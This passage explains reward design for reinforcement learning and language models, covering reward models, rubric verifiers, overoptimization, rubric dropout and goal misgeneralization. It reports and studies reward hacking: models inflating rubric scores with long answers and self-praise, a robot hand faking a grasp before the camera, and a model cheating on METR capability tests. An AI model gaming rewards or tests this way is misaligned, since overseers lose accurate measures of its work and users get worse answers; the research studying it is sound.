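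Measures used outside research are also incomplete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report how many miles their self-driving cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver lowers this figure but may raise miles per collision by preventing crashes. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the roads were. Each covers only distance and one kind of bad event, while Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should consider, including fuel, wear, passengers' comfort and obeying the law.

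### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched what it did and adjusted the weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

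They then watched 30 people design a reward for a small simulated world. All 30 had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

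This goal has a simple correct reward: 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

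One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The resulting rewards were:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

With these numbers, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. It earns 0.3 on most steps there. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way, and it then loses 1 on every step back to the water. The participant had rated how good each situation was, while the agent adds up rewards over the whole episode. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. They regard this as the main reason for the faulty rewards.

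Another drawback of trial and error is that it can fit the reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned the task with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

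These results come from a group made up mostly of students, who spent an hour working on one small grid. A professional with a month might do better. But the participants had an exact definition of success, which a factory manager who asks for "efficiency" hasn't provided. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn it, so that changes made to help learning don't change the definition of success.

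### Help with choosing the weights

People can judge choices between attempts more easily than weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore used such choices to help practitioners design a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The reward has eight weights, which normally differ greatly in size.

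One of the researchers watched pairs of landings and chose the better one in each. Eleven practitioners then tried to find reward weights that would rank each pair the same way. Five saw the return their weights gave each landing. The other six also saw an alignment score, which runs from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs where the reward's ranking matches the researcher's choice, minus the number where it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs. Matching on 12 pairs out of 15 would give (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

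Muslimani and colleagues trained new agents with each participant's final weights. The agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average when the designer had seen the alignment score and 20% of the time otherwise. With only eleven people and a standard error of nearly 20 points in each group, the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Even participants who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The score also depends on the choices it is compared with, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that it can mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

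Language models can do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. A program trains a policy with each one and evaluates the results, and the language model then revises the most promising reward functions. In one round for a robot arm that had to press a button, the model wrote eight working reward functions, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

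The paper tested 30 refinements to this process and found that only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback. All such methods need a way to decide which policy is best. Five of the six published methods in the comparison used a score that came with the benchmark, and the sixth had another model judge images of the robot. A factory has no benchmark score, so someone would need to choose w first.

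Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated them. Their ratings agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). Some robots scored well while moving in ways that both researchers found strange. A search can find better weights for a stated measure of success, but people may disagree about criteria that the measure leaves out.

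### Automatic checks

A program can directly check the results of some tasks, such as the maths answers and code edits described earlier. A program or model that checks an output and supplies the reward is a **verifier**. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that direct checks have worked very well for training language models on maths and coding, but that answers to many medical or scientific questions can't be checked this way.

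Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts the factory's orders by due date. The designer writes three tests: an ordinary list, an empty list and a list where two orders are due on the same day. The verifier runs the program on each list, compares its output with the expected one and gives a reward of 1 if all three match. Somebody has to write the tests and know the right outputs, but after that, checking another thousand programs takes only computing time. The score also leaves out everything the tests don't cover. A program would still get the full reward if it sorted a million orders too slowly to be useful, or if no other programmer could read it.

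Checks are less suited to goals that involve a trade-off. A program can verify that a schedule never assigns two jobs to one machine at the same time, but both X and Y could pass that test. To separate them, the designer needs a threshold, such as at most five late units, which Y meets and X doesn't. However, a schedule that ships 40 units with five late would also pass and receive the same reward as Y. The designer could add a minimum number of units, but choosing those two thresholds is no easier than choosing w.

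### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers can train a model to predict the score from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. They show people two attempts at the same task, such as two answers from a language model, and record which one each person prefers. A **reward model**, usually a neural network, then learns to give higher scores to the kind of attempt people choose.

Muslimani and colleagues describe the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses the **Bradley–Terry model** of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives attempts A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

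P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters:

| r_A − r_B | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log P(the attempt the person chose). If the model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they choose B. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores closer together.

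With this method, the factory's managers can settle w without ever naming it. Suppose the reward has the form c × (units − w × late units), where c sets the scale. Add a schedule U, which ships 100 units with 4 late. If 73% of managers prefer Y to X, the difference between those scores is 1, and if 73% prefer U to Y, that difference is also 1:

c(8w − 10) = 1

c(10 − 2w) = 1

The solution is w = 2 and c = 1/6. A neural network doesn't need a formula with named parts, so it can account for tone, clarity or anything else in an answer that affects people's choices, including qualities nobody thought to list.

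In the same example, U scores 2 points more than X, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88% of managers would prefer U. But nearly every manager would choose U, because it ships as many units as X with fewer late. The model's prediction is too low because it depends only on the difference in value, and some comparisons are much easier to make than others with the same difference.

The percentages can also hide disagreement. A 73% vote for Y could mean every manager is a little unsure, or that 73% firmly want punctuality and 27% firmly want volume. The reward model learns the same reward difference of 1 in both cases, and a controller that maximizes the reward will choose Y every time.

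Comparing attempts takes people's time, although the finished reward model can score new attempts without further comparisons. In the Lunar Lander study, one person judged 148 pairs. People can also judge only what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for robot arms doing simple jobs, but at only 0.26 for humanoid robots. The researchers point out that people watching a video struggle to judge how fast an awkwardly moving robot is going, or how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. Similarly, a factory manager comparing two reports would miss wear on the machine unless the reports included it.

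People make mistakes, and the standard loss can give one mistake a lot of weight. If the model scores A ten points above B and someone clicks on B by accident, the loss is about 10. Muslimani and colleagues propose an alternative loss, based on their alignment score, that never exceeds 2 per comparison. They prove that, in an idealized limit, random errors don't change which reward function is best, as long as each choice is more likely to be right than wrong. In three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with their loss did at least as well as those trained with the standard one.

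### Marking with a rubric

A **rubric** is a weighted list of criteria for scoring an answer. Developers use rubrics for open-ended answers, where a program can't check the result but a person can say what a good answer should contain. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the question, the answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or not met.

Mahmoud and colleagues give the formula. Write w_k for the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the verifier marks it as met and 0 if not. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward is

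R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k|

An answer gets points for each good feature it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks a language model which of the two schedules the factory should use. The model answers: "X ships 100 units with 10 late, and Y ships 90 with 2 late. X is better if the penalty for each late unit is less than 1.25 units. It also delivers 12 more units on time." The last sentence is wrong, because X delivers 90 − 88 = 2 more units on time. The rubric below is invented for this example.

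| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the shipped and late units for both schedules | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that the choice depends on the cost of a late unit | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions a cost missing from the figures, such as wear | 2 | No | 0 |
| Contains a calculation error | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 14, so the reward is 8/14 ≈ 0.57. Correcting the error would raise it to 12/14 ≈ 0.86, and adding a sentence about wear without correcting the error would raise it to 10/14 ≈ 0.71. A blank answer would get 4/14 ≈ 0.29 because it contains no calculation error, so even an answer that achieves nothing can get a reward of 0.29. This isn't a problem when training compares several answers to the same question, because a blank answer still scores below the others.

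Each criterion has its own verdict, so it is much easier to see why an answer scored 0.57 than it would be with a reward model. But someone has to write a rubric for every question, and choosing 5 and −4 is the same kind of decision as choosing w. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical questions, using rubrics that other researchers had generated automatically. With 16 answers to each question and five passes through the data, the verifier had to mark about a million answers.

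That makes a cheap verifier attractive, but cheap verifiers can be inaccurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several language models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, which costs much less to run, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave credit where the stronger models did not. The stronger models are also imperfect, and their agreement with human experts was well short of complete.

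Some of these errors are random, and others are consistent preferences, such as for longer answers or answers that praise themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a language-model judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, bias and noise. Averaging several scores for each answer reduces the noise but not the bias, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

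Even a perfectly accurate verifier can only check what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. This is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer could mislead. The schedule rubric has the same gap. It penalizes calculation errors, but an answer wouldn't lose points for taking ten pages to compare two schedules.

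## What happens when the score and the goal come apart?

The rubric for comparing schedules X and Y ignores length, and a longer answer has more chances to mention something on the rubric's list, so training on it will tend to make answers longer. This raises the score but makes the answers worse for the manager who has to read them. Raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal behind it is called **reward hacking**, and it can happen whenever the score is a proxy for the goal.

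In the best-known case, from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). People do the same kind of thing. Some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues compare the proxy with a "true" reward that expresses the goal exactly, assuming there is one. Write J for the expected return of a policy. The two rewards are **hackable** if there are policies π and π′ for which

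J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The rewards for the score and the goal are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score but makes the result worse. They are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. The owner might write a reward that leaves out some of the rooms.

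| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is hackable. The other proxy scores them equally. It never reverses the order of any two sets of rooms, because it leaves out only the kitchen, and cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for being one room behind elsewhere.

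But that holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, but the second has the higher true reward, at 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result also holds if only policies close to the best proxy score are allowed.

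Almost every proxy seems to be hackable by this definition, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is very strict. It counts any reversed pair, including pairs that would never come up in training. A robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would have a low score and a high true reward, but nobody expects a robot to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice.

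*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training on a proxy would be worse than not training at all. It starts from a base policy and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

### Why training finds the gap

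A proxy that is accurate for ordinary behavior can still go badly wrong under training. Suppose the factory manager likes answers of about 300 words, and an answer of L hundred words is worth 6L − L² to them. A reward model has seen only answers of 100 and 200 words, which are worth 5 and 8. It has learned the straight line through those points, 3L + 2.

| Words | Score from the reward model | True value |
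|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 11 | 9 |
| 400 | 14 | 8 |
| 500 | 17 | 5 |
| 600 | 20 | 0 |

The reward model scores every answer in its training data correctly, so testing it on similar answers would reveal no errors. But training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, and so away from the answers in that data. The score and the true value rise together until answers reach 300 words, and beyond that length the answer gets worse whenever the score rises.

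Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate this kind of failure from the effect of random errors. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores above average is then better than average too, but only by the fraction

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of its lead in score. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, because quality keeps rising with the score, just more slowly. Noise of this kind can't explain a fall in quality. A fall needs some other cause, such as a reward model that has learned "longer is better" from data in which that happened to be true.

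### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as a language model trains on an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used 100,000 comparisons from this model to train and check smaller reward models, then trained language models on the smaller models' scores.

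The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the larger model's score rose and then fell, a pattern known as **overoptimization**. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

For reinforcement learning, the large model's score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

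where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is three times β, for instance, quality peaks at d ≈ 7.4 and is back to its starting level at d ≈ 20.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality reached a higher peak. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

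The same curve appears in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious possible cause, didn't relieve the problem and may have made it worse.

Using a model in place of people also hides the mistakes that human judges make. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup can't capture mistakes like this, because it treats the large model's scores as the truth.

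### Staying close and stopping early

If quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, one remedy is to limit how far it moves. Developers often do this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not measurably change quality at any given distance. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

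With both remedies, the developer still has to find the peak. The training score doesn't show it, because that score keeps rising. Someone has to check the answers in another way from time to time, and that check will be either laborious or inaccurate, because otherwise the developer would have used it for training.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. In the length example, the manager would compare answers of 300 and 400 words, and the reward model would learn that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final quality. With α = 3β, one refresh halfway to the old peak would raise the quality there by 69%. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage,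 which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

Rubrics are proxies too, and in experiments published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a model exploits them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. For each subject, they did one run with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used the same training settings, including a small KL penalty.

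A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but took no part in training. Because the rubrics were the same, any difference between the panel's score and the training score comes from how the verifiers applied them.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training verifier now marked as met but had not at the previous check, then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members marked as not met. If the verifier newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members rejected four, the share would be 40%.

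| Subject | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credit. The true share of invalid credit is probably higher, because credit counted as valid if even one panel member agreed with it.

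The model improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and then fell to 0.36, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The larger models wrote better answers overall, but the share of rejected credit again rose by about 25 points.

The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score reached 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. A better verifier helps but doesn't remove the problem, since the panel still rejected about a seventh to a quarter of the new credit in the strong runs.

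### What the verifiers got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. We can illustrate the three main types with the schedule rubric:

- In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted part of what the criterion required. An answer might give the shipped units for both schedules but leave out the late ones.
- In 35%, it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. An answer might call lateness "a concern" without explaining that the choice depends on its cost.
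- In 29%, it accepted something on roughly the right topic. An answer might mention maintenance in general where the criterion asks for a cost missing from the figures.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same and changed little during training. The model was getting more credit from the same kinds of trick, rather than discovering new ones.

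Wang and colleagues deliberately added weaknesses to a judge to study which ones a model finds and how quickly. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

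The model found some features much sooner than others. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They calculated the odds that a successful answer contained a given feature and divided them by the odds for an unsuccessful answer. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
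|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

One plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't contribute to its success. A feature that often appears in good answers therefore becomes common early, and the model soon earns the bonus regularly. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so it took longer to spread. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, but they show that a short training run can look safe only because it ended before the model began exploiting the weakness.

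The damage could be large. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

### A signal for when to stop

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that a model had stopped improving. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the average log-probability per token it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model comes to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

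This difference followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and always peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak verifier, both stopped improving midway through training. The verifier's own score peaked at the last check or the one before it in every run, so it could not show that training should stop earlier.

However, the signal compares the model's ordinary answers with those it writes when told to follow the rubric, so it can't show that following the rubric is the wrong aim.

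### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for that problem in the medical model trained by the strong verifier. They asked the three panel models to compare its answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it did not.

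The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more of the subject but were worse in every other respect. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they contained more false claims. If the judges without the rubric are right, training made the model worse, which is a clear case of reward hacking by the standard in *Correlated Proxies*.

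These rubrics mostly reward answers for including something. By weight, the share of those criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about being correct or avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. People who write a rubric for a medical answer usually take it for granted that the answer should be short enough to read and stay on the question. The original model met these unstated expectations fairly well, but they earned no points, so training could make answers worse in these ways in exchange for a little more coverage.

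A more accurate verifier reduced the harm, though it still applied the same incomplete list. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even with the strong verifier, the model trained in science won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The strong verifier's model improved on HealthBench, but HealthBench is a poor check on the training rubric because it has the same bias. About three-quarters of the weight in its rubrics is also for including something.

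The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that was fully accurate. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, but the training rubrics mostly lacked it. The judges were also language models rather than doctors, and each combination of subject and verifier had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues add that they have shown only that incomplete rubrics and declining quality occur together. To show that one causes the other, they would need to change the rubrics, for example by adding more penalties, and train again.

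### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy, which Yang, Guo and colleagues proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), is to randomly leave some of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less dependable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, perhaps because it uses a tidy template that the judge marks as "well organized." The other leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The broadly better answer therefore gets a steadier signal.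 Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to separate test questions. The medical questions came from a hard subset of HealthBench and the science questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. The table shows the average score the stronger judge gave, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

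| Subject and model size | Nothing dropped | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria helped in most cases, especially in science, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. A developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a much better model than one who dropped criteria and trained to the end. Dropping criteria is most useful when looking for the peak is impractical or when a developer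 might miss it.

Dropping too many criteria also does harm. In medicine, the largest model scored slightly lower with 60% of the criteria removed than with none removed, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the current answers, did even worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

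Rubrics often include criteria that ask for the same thing, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and rewards the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three sizes.

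No method of dropping criteria can add one that the rubric lacks, so if the full rubric doesn't penalize ten-page answers, none of its subsets will. Each setting also had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

### Cheating on a test of ability

A test of a finished model can fail in the same way as a training reward, because it also uses a score as a substitute for what we want to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, summarizes a model's abilities as a **time horizon**. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

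If a model sometimes passes by cheating, its time horizon depends on how the evaluators count those attempts. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks that take a person 20 hours, but it cheated in half of those passes. If the evaluators count every pass, its success rate is 60% and its time horizon is above 20 hours. If they count cheating as failure, the rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 20 hours. If they leave out the attempts with cheating, the model passes 30 of every 70 remaining attempts, or 43%, and its time horizon is also below 20 hours.

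In June 2026, METR reported estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. It warned that none of these figures was a robust measure of what the model could do.

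## Does the trained system pursue the goal it was scored on?

The medical model wrote long answers because its rubric rewarded them, so a better rubric would have helped. But even a perfect reward doesn't determine what a system will do in new situations, because different aims can earn the same reward during training.

Suppose the factory's reward is exactly right, and the controller earns the most by servicing worn machines and running the others. In the plant where it trains, mechanics hang a red tag on every worn machine. The controller could learn to respond to the wear or to the tag.

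| Machine | Rule "service worn machines" | Rule "service tagged machines" | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plant: worn, tagged | Service | Service | Service |
| Training plant: sound, no tag | Run | Run | Run |
| New plant: worn, no tag | Service | Run | Service |
| New plant: sound, tagged | Run | Service | Run |

The two rules earn the same reward in the training plant, however long training lasts. The controller learns whichever rule is easier for its network, and a red tag is probably easier to detect than wear. In a plant that puts red tags on new machines, the red-tag rule gets every decision wrong.

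The manager's goal, the reward and what the trained controller tends to bring about are therefore three separate things. Reward hacking comes from a gap between the goal and the reward. In **goal misgeneralization**, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what the reward measured. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems. A reward hacker scores well on its training reward, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the factory example: training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

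### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward matches the goal exactly. Every level has a new layout, but during training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places within reach.

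The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent practiced on 100,000 levels and then got the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

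When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably in the test. Ignoring the coin must have reduced the training reward only slightly. If a policy that ignored the coin finished every level and still hit the coin in 55% of the randomized levels, it would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points, compared with 10 for a policy that always got the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found another fix, which was to let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then learned to find it anywhere in the test levels.

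These fixes work well when the designer knows which two things to separate. It's easy to move a coin away from a wall, but a factory's designer may never notice that tags and wear always go together.

It's also hard to say exactly what the agent had learned. Its critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Neither the policy nor the critic had learned "get the coin". The policy had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "reach the wall".

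To distinguish this failure from incompetence, they compare two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over the goals it might have, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. They define goal misgeneralization as cases where the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal explanation. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid. When an agent went to the goal's old location, its path was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation than under the other. When an agent got stuck after its starting point was changed, the probability that it was pursuing any goal was only 7%.

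A simpler check is to score the agent on the aim it seems to have picked up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with a simulated mouse that might have learned to go to a corner instead of the cheese it used to find there. Where the mouse did badly at getting cheese, it did well at reaching the corner, so it could still navigate.

### Which aim does the system pick up?

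Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that are easier to detect than the real one, or that succeed more often. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless.

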